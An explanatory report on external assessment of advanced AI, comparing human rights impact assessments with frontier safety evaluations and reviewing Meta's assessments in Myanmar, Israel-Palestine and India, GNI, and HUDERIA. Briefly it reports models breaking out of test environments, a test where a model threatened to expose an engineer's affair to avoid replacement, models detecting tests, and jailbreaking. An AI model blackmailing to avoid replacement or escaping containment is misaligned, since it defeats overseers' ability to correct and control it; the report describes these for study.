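# Independent assessment of human rights and safety risks from advanced AI

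## How human rights assessments and AI safety evaluations work

Independent assessment of advanced AI means that people outside the company that builds an AI model examine what harm the model may do and how well the company guards against it. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The few companies that build these models, called developers, have until recently done most of the judging themselves, picking and running the tests, deciding whether the results are good enough and choosing what to publish. Deployers are the hospitals, employers, police forces and other bodies that use an AI system, usually one built by someone else.

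Pressure to change this arrangement grew in 2026. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed red lines and "independent verification" in *HRC63* (2026), his opening statement to the September session of the UN Human Rights Council. A week later, he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation by frontier companies was "nowhere near sufficient", according to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a UN News story on Global Issues. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that some of their models had broken out of testing environments.

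Human rights impact assessment and frontier safety evaluation are both relevant to how outside verification might work. The first grew out of disputes over mines, oil fields and clothing factories, and it examines how a business affects people. The second is much newer. AI companies and research groups have developed it, mostly since 2023, to find out whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks. Few people have worked in both fields, and the word "risk" means something different in each.

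### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the common reference for human rights work in companies. John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, drafted the 31 principles for the UN, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them that June. They rest on three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, so they should avoid infringing them and address any harm they are involved in. Victims should have access to remedy through courts, other public bodies or a company's own complaints procedure.

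Ruggie deliberately gave states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility". A state's duty comes from law, chiefly the treaties it has ratified. A company's responsibility is an expectation that applies wherever it operates, whatever the local law, but it is not itself a legal obligation. The responsibility covers at least the rights in the Universal Declaration, the two 1966 covenants and the core labour standards, a wider range than the privacy and discrimination cases that dominate writing on AI and rights. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen endangers the right to life, so the harms that worry safety researchers also fall within the Principles.

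A company meets its responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and accounting for its harms to people's rights. *Guiding Principle 17*, reproduced on the Global NAPs website, outlines the process, and Principles 18 to 21 describe each step.

- **Assess (Principle 18).** The company identifies actual and potential harms, drawing on human rights expertise and consulting the groups who may suffer them. This step is the human rights impact assessment, or HRIA.
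- **Act (Principle 19).** It feeds the findings into the departments that can do something about them, with a budget and a person in charge.
- **Track (Principle 20).** It checks whether its measures work, using indicators and feedback from inside and outside, including from the people on the receiving end.
- **Communicate (Principle 21).** It tells the public, and especially those people, what it has done. Where the risk of severe harm is high, it should report formally.

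*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, explains what the assessment involves for AI. A business must first know which AI systems it and its partners run, and many do not. It then maps the possible harms of each system in its setting, examines the data behind it, and seeks out people at heightened risk, such as children, Indigenous Peoples and persons with disabilities. It repeats the assessment when it adds new systems or circumstances change. The Working Group, a panel of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, also gave examples of the later steps. The clothing retailer H&M regularly reviews its AI products after release. In Spain, the delivery company Just Eat signed a collective agreement in 2021 that set up a commission to supervise changes to the algorithms that affect its workers. Several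 of these examples came from written submissions to the Working Group, and they are evidence that procedures exist but not that the procedures prevent harm.

The four steps do not require a company to use an outside assessor. Principle 18 allows it to draw on "internal and/or independent external" expertise, and under the commentary to Principle 21, independent verification can make a report more credible but is not required. A developer could therefore comply fully with the Principles while assessing itself, provided that it consulted the people at risk.

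### Why severity outranks likelihood

No company can deal with every harm at once. Under Principle 24, companies should first address the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people suffer it) and irremediability (the extent to which it cannot be put right). A harm can be severe without being high on all three.

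Ordinary corporate risk management, by contrast, often scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two scores. Suppose a chatbot insults many users with mild stereotypes and, very rarely, encourages a suicidal user to die. The insults might score 5 × 2 = 10 and the encouragement of suicide 1 × 5 = 5, so the company would work on the insults first. Under Principle 24, it would address the encouragement of suicide first because that harm is more severe. The United Nations' interpretive guide to the corporate responsibility to respect human rights (2012) makes severity the main factor, so a low probability does not offset a high severity. Likelihood still helps to rank harms of similar severity.

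One reason for the rule is that "impact" on a company's chart usually means impact on the company, such as fines, lost sales or bad press, whereas a human rights risk is a risk to people. Another is that multiplication lets small harms to many people outweigh the loss of one person's life, and rights exist partly to prevent that trade-off. A third is that compensation does little for someone the harm has killed.

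Applied to frontier AI, the rule would put a pandemic or the loss of human control over AI first, even if it were improbable, because either would rank at the top for scale, scope and irremediability. That helps those who want human rights assessors to take catastrophic risk seriously. But the Principles set no probability below which a speculative harm can be disregarded, so a company could cite remote catastrophes to justify postponing work on discrimination that is already happening. Türk discussed existential risk and the effects of AI on employment, democracy and the environment in the same speech without ranking them. An assessment that covered both existential risk and these other effects would have to rank them or give each its own staff and budget.

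### Causing, contributing and being linked

How much a company must do about a harm depends on how the company is involved. Under Principle 13, reproduced with its commentary in *Pillar 2* by the non-profit centre Shift, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm.

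A developer *causes* an invasion of privacy if it trains a model on patients' records that it took from a badly secured hospital website, and the model repeats one patient's diagnosis to strangers. No one else's decision comes between the developer's actions and the harm.

Suppose a developer sells employers a model that ranks job applicants. The developer's own tests show that the model marks down people who write in a second language, but it advertises the product as fair. If employers then reject these applicants, the developer has *contributed* to their rejection.

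A developer is linked to a harm if, for example, a reseller breaks the developer's terms and supplies its general-purpose model to a security service, which uses it to identify dissidents from intercepted messages. The developer neither did this nor encouraged it, but its product was used to do it.

In the hospital case the developer must stop the harm and provide remedy. In the hiring case it must end its own contribution, share in the remedy and press the employers to change. In the dissident case it may offer remedy but doesn't owe it. It must still use its leverage, meaning its power to change the behaviour of whoever does the harm, and might do so by cutting off the reseller. These positions can change. A company's "activities" include omissions, as the commentary in Shift makes clear, so a developer that learned of the security service and kept supplying the reseller would be moving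 from being linked to the harm towards contributing to it.

Frontier developers worry a good deal about misuse by outsiders. In such cases the developer usually contributes to the harm or is linked to it, depending on how foreseeable the misuse was and what the developer did to stop it. If a model broke out of a test and damaged another firm's servers, the developer would seem to have caused the harm, because no outsider would have misused the model.

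Companies sometimes dispute their role in the chain. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights cites Spain's national football league, which received a fine for allegedly introducing biometric identification in stadiums without a data protection assessment. The league disputed the fine, arguing that it was not the one processing the data. Such disputes are likely to be common with AI, because data suppliers, a developer, a cloud company, a reseller and a deployer may all have contributed to a single decision about a person.

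### How developers test frontier models

A frontier safety evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing.

Capability tests use tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity. Testers ask an AI model to answer virology exam questions, attack practice computer networks, or complete software projects that would take an engineer days. In an uplift trial, which is more expensive, researchers randomly assign novices to work with the model or with ordinary internet search only, and compare how far each group gets. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Testers therefore give the model tools and repeated attempts, and sometimes remove its training to refuse dangerous requests. The result is still a lower bound, because somebody with more time or a better method may get more out of the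 same model.

In tests of tendency, evaluators put the model in a situation and observe what it does. Anthropic described one such test in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and that the engineer was having an affair. In many runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Türk was probably referring to an experiment of this sort when he spoke to the Council about AI that blackmails its developers. The engineer and the affair were invented, and it is disputed how far such behaviour carries over to real use, especially because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

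Safeguards are the refusals, filters and account monitoring meant to keep users from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities. Specialists called red-teamers test them by acting as attackers and looking for jailbreaks, which are wordings or tricks that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. They report the share of attacks that succeed, or how many hours experts needed to find a jailbreak that works on many questions.

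A company uses the results to apply its safety framework, a published policy on severe risks. Anthropic issued the first such framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A framework sets thresholds and describes what the company should do if a model crosses them. One typical threshold is that a model could give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. If the tests show this, or cannot rule it out, the company should add stronger safeguards before release and better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft. At release, the company publishes a system card, which describes the tests and their results. Some developers also issue risk reports, in which they assess the remaining danger and explain how the evidence supports their conclusion. The company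 sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, and all three companies have rewritten their frameworks.

An auditor checks a claim, for example that a company ran every test its framework requires, against records and a stated standard, then reaches a conclusion. This may not involve testing any model. How sure the auditor must be before signing depends on the level of assurance the parties have agreed. An evaluation, by contrast, may have no pass mark. People in the field call both evaluators and auditors "third-party assessors" if they come from outside the company. The label is a weak guide to independence, because it also covers a professor whom the company selects, pays and binds to secrecy.

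### People or model

| | Human rights impact assessment | Frontier safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | People, in a particular place and use | A model, often before release |
| Question | Whose rights may suffer, and how gravely? | What can the model do, and do the safeguards hold? |
| Usual evidence | Interviews, complaints, records of past harm, legal analysis | Test scores, transcripts, success rates of attacks, uplift trials |
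| People consulted | Rights-holders, unions, civil society, human rights experts | Specialists in biology, computer security and machine learning |
| What comes first | The most severe harm to people | The risks for which the company has set thresholds |

A rights-holder is anyone whose rights an AI system may harm, whether or not they use it. For example, a job applicant rejected by a screening program never used the program herself, so she doesn't appear in the model's test results. An assessor who interviewed applicants might find her, but could interview people for a year without learning that the model can design a toxin, because nobody has yet used it for that. The best argument for combining interviews with model testing is that each can find problems the other misses.

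Human rights assessments and AI safety evaluations are hard to combine because their units of analysis differ. A human rights assessment needs a specific setting, such as a welfare office and its claimants, but a general-purpose model is used in thousands of settings, most of which its developer will never see. Consultation is similarly difficult, because warehouse workers can elect a representative, but everyone is a rights-holder in an engineered pandemic, and it is unclear whom an assessor should invite.

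Human rights assessments and AI safety evaluations differ less in technique. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says that businesses deploying AI will need, among other things, to test for bias and to use adversarial testing, or red-teaming, to find unexpected risks. A model test can therefore serve as one piece of evidence in a human rights assessment. Safety frameworks in which testimony from rights-holders could stop a release are harder to find.

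### What the UN and the OECD ask for

For its 2025 report, the Working Group drew on more than 75 written submissions and held consultations, which it said showed an "urgent need" for independent oversight bodies that audit AI systems and hold public and private actors to account. It recommended that states ensure independent oversight, require documentation of what a system can and cannot do, and require public and private bodies to register the AI they deploy. It also recommended shifting the burden of proof for AI-related harm from the victim to the business or authority. It wanted some uses, including mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring, to be prohibited rather than assessed case by case.

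The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wrote about states and businesses that buy and deploy AI but do not develop it, and chiefly about narrow AI (systems built for one task), which limits how far its work applies here. Although it did not cover development, it noted that the responsibility to respect rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life. It suggested that buyers might influence developers by acting together, since one customer has little leverage over a large AI company, and by demanding documentation in their contracts. It also observed that only a few large businesses develop AI and that buyers are often locked in to one supplier, which makes a threat to switch less convincing.

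In a separate 2025 report, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) recommended that companies developing AI carry out due diligence, set up effective grievance mechanisms and engage with the groups concerned, according to *United Nations*, a summary of the report by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. These steps come from the Guiding Principles, and the office extended them to the companies that the Working Group had left out.

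In its report of 18 June 2026, the same office urged states to make human rights impact assessments of AI systems compulsory, along with independent audits and checks on how the systems perform in actual use, according to the digital governance project CADE in *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. It also recommended that supervisory authorities be able to order independent audits in higher-risk settings. Regulation should cover the whole supply chain, including developers, according to a second CADE summary, *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. The office also wanted states to remove excessive claims of trade secrecy that keep people from getting justice, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes in *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Secrecy is a common reason for refusing access to outside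 assessors.

In this report, "due diligence" means a process when applied to companies and a standard of conduct in international law when applied to states. In *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, García Salamanca traces how the office derived the standard for states from cases such as the Trail Smelter arbitration, over fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States. A state falls short if it fails to act on a harm that it knew or should have known about. On this view, researchers have documented algorithmic bias so thoroughly that no government can plead ignorance. Where a state cannot adequately assess or reduce the risk of using a system in a field such as policing or welfare, it may have to do without the system. García Salamanca criticizes the office for offering advice to states that lack the will or skill to meet these obligations, rather than proposing a binding mechanism.

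The most detailed procedure for companies is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, published on 19 February 2026 (Petterson, *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*). It covers enterprises that develop AI and those that use it. Its six steps are the UN's four, preceded by a policy commitment and followed by remediation. The guidance describes itself as fuller than existing AI risk frameworks on consulting stakeholders and repairing harm. In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, AusNCP, Australia's contact point for the OECD's business guidelines, calls it the most comprehensive guidance of its kind. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, speaking for civil society groups that lobbied over the text, says they were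 disappointed that it fails to identify the many risks of AI to people and the environment. Both judgements may be fair, because a company can learn from the guidance how to run the process but needs another source for a full list of risks.

### What binds a developer

None of these UN and OECD texts legally binds developers. The Guiding Principles have no court to enforce them, and the 2025 and 2026 reports contain recommendations. In *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, written for the Institute for Ethics in AI, Yuval Shany reports that the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI without a vote on 6 October 2026. Council resolutions do not bind companies either. The OECD guidance is voluntary, but governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises must run a National Contact Point, where anyone with a legitimate interest can bring a complaint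 against a company. The contact point can offer mediation and publish its findings, but it cannot impose a fine.

Human rights treaties bind states and apply to developers only through laws that states pass. The Council of Europe's convention on AI covers public authorities and private actors working for them, and it has an accompanying voluntary assessment method called HUDERIA. Each signatory may decide how far to apply the convention's measures to other companies, which the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights called a gap in protection. Developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but California now requires large developers to publish and follow one. The EU AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. However, the Act requires certain deployers, rather than the developers, to carry out its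 fundamental rights impact assessment.

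## Facebook in Myanmar and the human rights assessments that followed

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Facebook was the main source of news for many people in Myanmar, and army officers, monks and politicians had used it to spread hatred of Muslims. In 2018 Facebook hired BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy with corporate members, to assess its impact on human rights in the country. BSR started work in May, nine months after the army's campaign began, and Facebook published the report on 5 November. The report is one of the few human rights impact assessments of a technology company that outsiders can read in full.

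### How BSR assessed Facebook

According to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), Facebook paid for the assessment and commented on the report before its release, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, once to join meetings that Facebook had arranged and once on their own. They spoke to about 60 people, including human rights defenders, local civil society groups, start-ups, government representatives and foreign investors. BSR kept their names secret for their safety and gave no breakdown of the 60, so readers cannot tell how many had suffered harm themselves. BSR also interviewed Facebook employees and read company documents.

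The assessors began with all the rights in the Universal Declaration, the main UN treaties and the core labour conventions, and asked which of them Facebook might affect in Myanmar. They then judged each possible harm on six factors: the three components of severity, the likelihood of the harm over the next five years, how closely Facebook was connected to it, and how much leverage Facebook had.

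The interviews revealed details that someone at headquarters could easily miss. Myanmar had about 20 million Facebook users, roughly as many as it had internet users. Phone shops sold handsets with Facebook accounts already set up, and some shop owners later used the passwords to extort money from customers. Most people shared a post by copying its text instead of pressing "share", so deleting the original would leave the copies in place. Interviewees suggested that Facebook search for copied text and let its reviewers see whole comment threads. Facebook told BSR that it already knew of such ideas or handled some cases differently.

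BSR ranked threats to life and physical safety first. Most local interviewees worried more about violence than about Facebook deleting too much content. "I'm dealing with scenarios where lives are at risk," one said. Facebook had no staff or offices in Myanmar, and by August 2018 it employed only 60 Myanmar language experts to review posts.

BSR concluded that Facebook was "directly linked" to the incitement through users who broke its rules, but had neither caused nor contributed to it. On that finding, Facebook would owe victims of the incitement no remedy under the Guiding Principles. BSR did find that Facebook had contributed to violations of free expression by mistakenly deleting legitimate posts. BSR's conclusion on incitement is open to doubt, because failing to act can count as contributing, and BSR itself recorded that civil society groups had been warning Facebook since 2012.

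BSR's assessment was not an audit, because it applied no auditing standard and did not judge whether Facebook's policies worked in practice. For example, it repeated Facebook's figure that the company itself had found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% in late 2017. That figure leaves out hate speech that stayed on the platform.

### What Facebook changed and what critics missed in the report

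BSR recommended that Facebook adopt a human rights policy, publish regular updates, and assess other high-risk countries. It also called for stricter enforcement against misinformation that could lead to violence, separate enforcement figures for Myanmar, a way to preserve deleted posts as evidence, and a plan for the 2020 election.

Facebook accepted that it had not done enough before 2018. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) listed the company's changes. Facebook had raised the number of reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages to 99, started removing misinformation that might contribute to imminent violence, and reduced the spread of graphic posts while reviewers checked them. It was also preserving data from accounts it had removed. By August 2020, it had begun giving some of that data to the UN body that collects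 evidence of crimes in Myanmar. Facebook adopted a human rights policy in March 2021 and published its first annual human rights report in July 2022.

Only some of these changes can be credited to the assessment. Facebook changed its policy on violent misinformation in July 2018 and banned the head of the army and 19 other people and organisations in August, while BSR was still working on the assessment. The ban came as a UN fact-finding mission released its first findings on the atrocities. One of BSR's interviewees said that Facebook had acted in earnest only after a letter from civil society groups attracted attention.

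The main criticism was that BSR focused on the future and said little about 2017. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), published on the law blog Opinio Juris, pointed out that companies should "identify and assess" harms under Principle 18 of the Guiding Principles, while BSR's stated aim was to "identify and prioritize" them. The post also criticized BSR for not addressing the UN mission's criticisms of Facebook, which included slow responses to threats against human rights defenders. The post was wrong to say that BSR had ignored harms "directly linked" to a company, since BSR applied that category to several rights. But it was right about the past, because BSR's approach suited planning for an election and left open what Facebook had known in 2017 and what it owed the people harmed. None of the key recommendations in BSR's summary is for Facebook to compensate anyone. The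 closest is to help civil society groups tell victims where they might seek remedy.

### Israel and Palestine

BSR's 2022 assessment of the company's conduct in Israel and Palestine examined the past much more closely. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board, which the company had set up to review its content decisions, recommended an independent examination of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Facebook, Inc., which renamed itself Meta that October, again hired BSR. To get started quickly, the company commissioned "rapid" due diligence instead of a full HRIA, according to Meta (2025).

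This time BSR studied internal data on enforcement as well as individual cases. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. One likely cause was that Meta had a classifier (a program that flags posts likely to break the rules) for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Some Arabic posts may also have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Meta's rules against praising terrorist organisations carried heavy penalties and were easier for Palestinians to break, because Hamas governed Gaza. In one case, a contractor's employee copying names from a US sanctions list blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, intending to block an armed group, but Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam.

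BSR described this pattern as unintentional bias and found no evidence of intentional bias. It also found that Meta had left up incitement against both Palestinians and Israelis and had no measure of antisemitic content. There were no figures for how often posts in each language broke the rules, so BSR could not say what the right removal rate would have been. BSR also judged the internal data too unreliable to publish in detail, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

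BSR made 21 recommendations. Sissons (2022) reported in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* that Meta committed to 10, accepted four in part, agreed to study six and declined one. According to Lawfare, the recommendation it declined was to fund public research on how social media companies should apply counterterrorism law.

In its final update, in December 2025, Meta counted 16 recommendations as implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. The count is generous, because "complete" includes partial implementation and the 16 include four that Meta had earlier filed under "no further action" because it was already doing them. BSR had asked for more staff and resources for the channels through which trusted groups report urgent problems. Meta clarified what the channels were for, improved the reporting tools, and marked the item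 complete "in line with the spirit of the recommendation". It dropped a proposal to track hate speech according to which group was attacked, citing limited resources. Meta began sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis BSR had studied and 13 months into the war in Gaza.

### India

Meta commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its impact in India, where critics accused it of letting hatred of Muslims and other minorities spread. The firm interviewed 40 civil society representatives, academics and journalists, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Platforms In India Found Exposed To Human Rights Risks*. By January 2022, rights groups were protesting the delay of the report. The Wall Street Journal had reported that some of them feared Meta was narrowing the study through technical objections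 and demands for more data, according to JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022).

That July, Meta released a four-page summary it had written itself. The summary mentioned that Foley Hoag had made recommendations but did not disclose them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook accused of whitewashing long awaited human rights report on India*. Meta then told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish anything more, according to the group's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022).

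The free expression group ARTICLE 19 argued in *Meta* that security concerns could justify blacking out specific passages but not withholding the report. It also saw significance in Meta's disclaiming agreement with Foley Hoag's findings. That point is weaker, because Meta attached nearly the same disclaimer to its update on Israel and Palestine, where it says it carried out most of the recommendations.

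| | Myanmar | Israel and Palestine | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | BSR | BSR | Foley Hoag |
| Period of work | May to September 2018 | September 2021 to April 2022 | Commissioned in 2019 or 2020 (accounts differ) |
| People consulted outside the company | About 60 | Number not stated | 40 |
| Main focus | Future risks | One past crisis | Risks from third parties |
| What the public can read | The full report | Findings and all 21 recommendations | A four-page summary by Meta |

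### Timing, scope and disclosure

All three assessments came after people had complained of serious harm, and in Myanmar after mass killing. Entering a new market is a standard time for an HRIA. If assessors had conducted one when Facebook was first spreading in Myanmar, they could have checked how many of the company's reviewers read Burmese. The release of a frontier model is a similar occasion, although assessors would have to ask people about harms they have not yet experienced.

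An assessment's label is a poor guide to its depth. The "rapid" exercise produced more specific findings about Meta's conduct than the full HRIA of Myanmar because BSR had a narrow question and access to enforcement data. Outsiders who commission or negotiate an assessment of an AI company should therefore focus more on the question and access to data than on whether the work counts as an HRIA.

Because Facebook published BSR's Myanmar assessment, anyone can compare its 21 recommendations with Meta's account of what it did and see where that account is too favorable. Nobody outside Meta and Foley Hoag can do this for the India assessment. Safety is a real reason for secrecy, but one way to protect interviewees is to withhold their names, as BSR did in the Myanmar report. Facebook then published that report unredacted, which Allison-Hope (2018) welcomed on BSR's behalf in *Our human rights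 impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*.

In all three cases the company chose and paid the assessor, an arrangement that can bias auditors, as experimental evidence from India shows.

### Adding rights to AI assessments

BSR has since adapted its method to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It published a set of eight guides for companies in February 2025. The third, BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), sets out seven steps:

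1. Decide what to assess, such as a model, a product or a sale to a particular customer.
2. Get the cooperation of the teams whose help the assessors will need.
3. Collect background material, including the results of technical tests.
4. Interview staff and outsiders.
5. Go through every internationally recognised right and write down how the system could affect it.
6. Rate each effect by severity and likelihood.
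7. Choose a response according to the company's role in the harm and its leverage.

Going through every right helps assessors notice how one harm leads to another. In one of BSR's examples, a chatbot reveals someone's personal data, somebody else publishes it, and an attacker uses it to find the person, which turns a privacy problem into a threat to life. BSR also asks assessors to consider harms that build up, such as the damage an image generator may do by producing the same stereotype for years, even though a single image does little.

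Few companies can run all seven steps for every new feature, so BSR suggests using a short questionnaire to pick out risky products, customers and countries for fuller assessment, and adding human rights to the tests that AI companies already run. In a model evaluation, the list of rights can help testers decide what to measure. In fairness testing, it can help them choose which groups to compare, including people who have to stay hidden and so cannot easily complain. Reviewers of training data can start by correcting the errors that could do the most serious harm, for example in a chatbot that gives health advice. Red-teamers can ask a model about applying for asylum, because a wrong answer could make someone lose the chance to apply.

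Engineers would still do the measuring, but human rights would influence what they measure and who takes part. BSR observed that red teams for generative AI had so far consisted mainly of technical experts from Western settings. Assessors would also use the test results in the HRIA. If red-teamers found a jailbreak that worked in only one language, the assessors could ask who speaks that language and what harm might follow.

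The guide is weaker on catastrophic risks. Its sample questions for model developers link the right to life mostly to violent, obscene or hateful output, and none covers biological weapons or loss of control. The rating step could also understate such risks, because BSR combines severity and likelihood into a single measure, "salience", and says that numerical scores can help. An assessor who simply added the scores could rank an unlikely catastrophe below a common nuisance, although BSR warns that scores should not constrain professional judgement.

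BSR acknowledges that HRIAs are hard to quantify, cannot replace technical tests, and may miss effects on society as a whole. Richard Ringfield of BSR raised the last problem at a panel in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025). He said that many of AI's largest effects, such as those on education and jobs, would be on society more than on individuals. Jhalak Kakkar, who works on technology law in India, replied that lawyers were already extending rights to groups, for instance through group privacy.

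### Consulting people, or summaries of them

Consultation will be the hardest step for a general-purpose AI developer. BSR concedes that reaching affected people directly is "challenging" and suggests using existing channels such as user experience research. But that research covers only users, so in Myanmar it would have missed any Rohingya villager who had never used Facebook.

AI tools can save assessors time by reading and summarising thousands of complaints. In BIICL's *No Walkovers*, an essay that grew out of a roundtable in June 2026, Rowena Rodrigues of the consultancy Trilateral Research argues against relying on them. She accepts that AI can help assessors plan their work, search records and find gaps in the evidence, but she objects to treating an AI summary as a complete account of what affected people think. A tool may miss harms that nobody has documented, especially among people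 who are not online, or drop a vulnerable group's view because few people expressed it. Rodrigues wants a named person to take responsibility at each stage, with the power to overrule the tool, and a record of which tools the assessors used and where they disagreed with the output.

The essay reports no trial comparing AI with human assessors, and better tools may overcome some of the weaknesses it lists, but two parts of its argument don't depend on how good the tools are. No tool can summarise testimony that nobody has collected, so someone must first ask about things like the phone shops in Myanmar. And people who are consulted can question the assessors and object to their priorities, which they cannot do if a program only processes their old complaints.

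### What AI developers have published

By February 2025, BSR and others had carried out many stand-alone human rights assessments of AI for companies, but nobody had published one in full. The closest example BSR could cite was an executive summary of its 2019 assessment of a Google tool that recognises celebrities.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies, looked at 200 technology companies in 2025. According to its *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, none showed evidence of a comprehensive HRIA of the AI systems it developed, bought or used. Of the 200, 77 had published AI principles, 41 had included respect for human rights in them, and 24 had explained how they governed AI internally. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before. Microsoft came closest to meeting the Alliance's standard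 for an HRIA, with an assessment it had commissioned of technology licensed to law enforcement agencies.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, and some may have done good work in private. The 200 companies include chipmakers, telephone companies and services such as Spotify, so the result describes the whole technology sector, not just frontier developers.

Among those developers, Google, Meta and Microsoft have the longest record on human rights. Alexandria Walden of Google told the June 2025 panel that the company has a corporate policy committing it to the Guiding Principles, that its board reviews human rights risks, and that its AI principles reinforce that commitment. But Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on their policies, found in *Digital platforms* that Google had failed to align its AI principles with international human rights standards and had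 retreated in February 2025 from earlier commitments not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance. Meta also has a human rights policy and has published HRIAs on subjects such as encrypted messaging. Microsoft told the digital rights group Access Now that outsiders were reviewing the main human rights risks in its supply chain, operations and products, and promised to share a summary.

Alexandra Reeve Givens and Karen Kornbluh wrote in Gulf Times in 2025 that most AI companies had not acknowledged their human rights responsibilities. They urged leading AI companies outside the Global Network Initiative to make use of it. Givens runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, which helped found the initiative.

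### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings together technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. Its members promise to protect free expression and privacy, particularly when governments demand that they delete content or hand over data. Every two to three years, an outside assessor examines each member company's policies and a set of real cases, according to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*. In the 2021/2022 round, assessors reviewed 11 companies, conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases, according to *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023).

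GNI has stronger safeguards for independence than Meta's one-off commissions had. Its board accredits the assessors, who must disclose conflicts of interest. For 12 months after an assessment, they may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. The assessor's report goes to GNI's board, which decides whether the company has passed. If the company fails, the board can demand corrections, place it under special review and eventually expel it.

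But the test is lenient. A company passes if it is making "good-faith efforts" to apply the principles "with improvement over time". Companies have seats on the board that judges them, and they can suggest redactions before the board sees a report. The public gets combined results and mostly anonymous cases. Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) states that claims of attorney-client privilege limited what assessors could see at the three companies.

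GNI assessments are also narrow in scope, because assessors mainly examine how companies deal with governments. In 2018 BSR noted that Facebook had passed its most recent GNI assessment, in 2016. Hate speech was already spreading on Facebook in Myanmar by then. A frontier AI developer could likewise pass while its model encouraged users to harm themselves.

Min Thu Aung of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) said at the June 2025 panel that GNI's principles apply to AI where governments make demands of AI services, and that companies should carry out due diligence on those services. GNI was then still exploring how its company assessments should deal with AI. Its list for the 2024/2025 assessment round included Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A company missing from the list may still have joined GNI, because new members assess themselves first.

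## The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, though every EU member belongs to it. Governments agreed on HUDERIA for both public bodies and companies, whereas BSR wrote its guides for companies.

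### A voluntary method beside a treaty

In 2019 the Council of Europe set up a committee to consider rules for AI, which asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for a first proposal. On 28 November 2024 a successor committee adopted the HUDERIA Methodology, which describes the steps of an assessment in general terms. The successor committee then wrote detailed lists of risks for the first step, context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states, approved these lists on 25 February 2026. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both the methodology and the lists.

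The committee that adopted HUDERIA also negotiated the Framework Convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The Council of Europe (2024) planned three tiers: a general duty in Article 16 of the convention to manage AI's risks and impacts, a non-binding methodology, and a non-binding model for putting the methodology into practice. States that join the convention must therefore manage the risks, but they may use HUDERIA, parts of it or another method. The 2026 edition includes a statement that HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". This is odd, because the Council of Europe has told its technology committee to write further parts of HUDERIA to support the convention's implementation. The disclaimer probably reassures states that already have their own methods.

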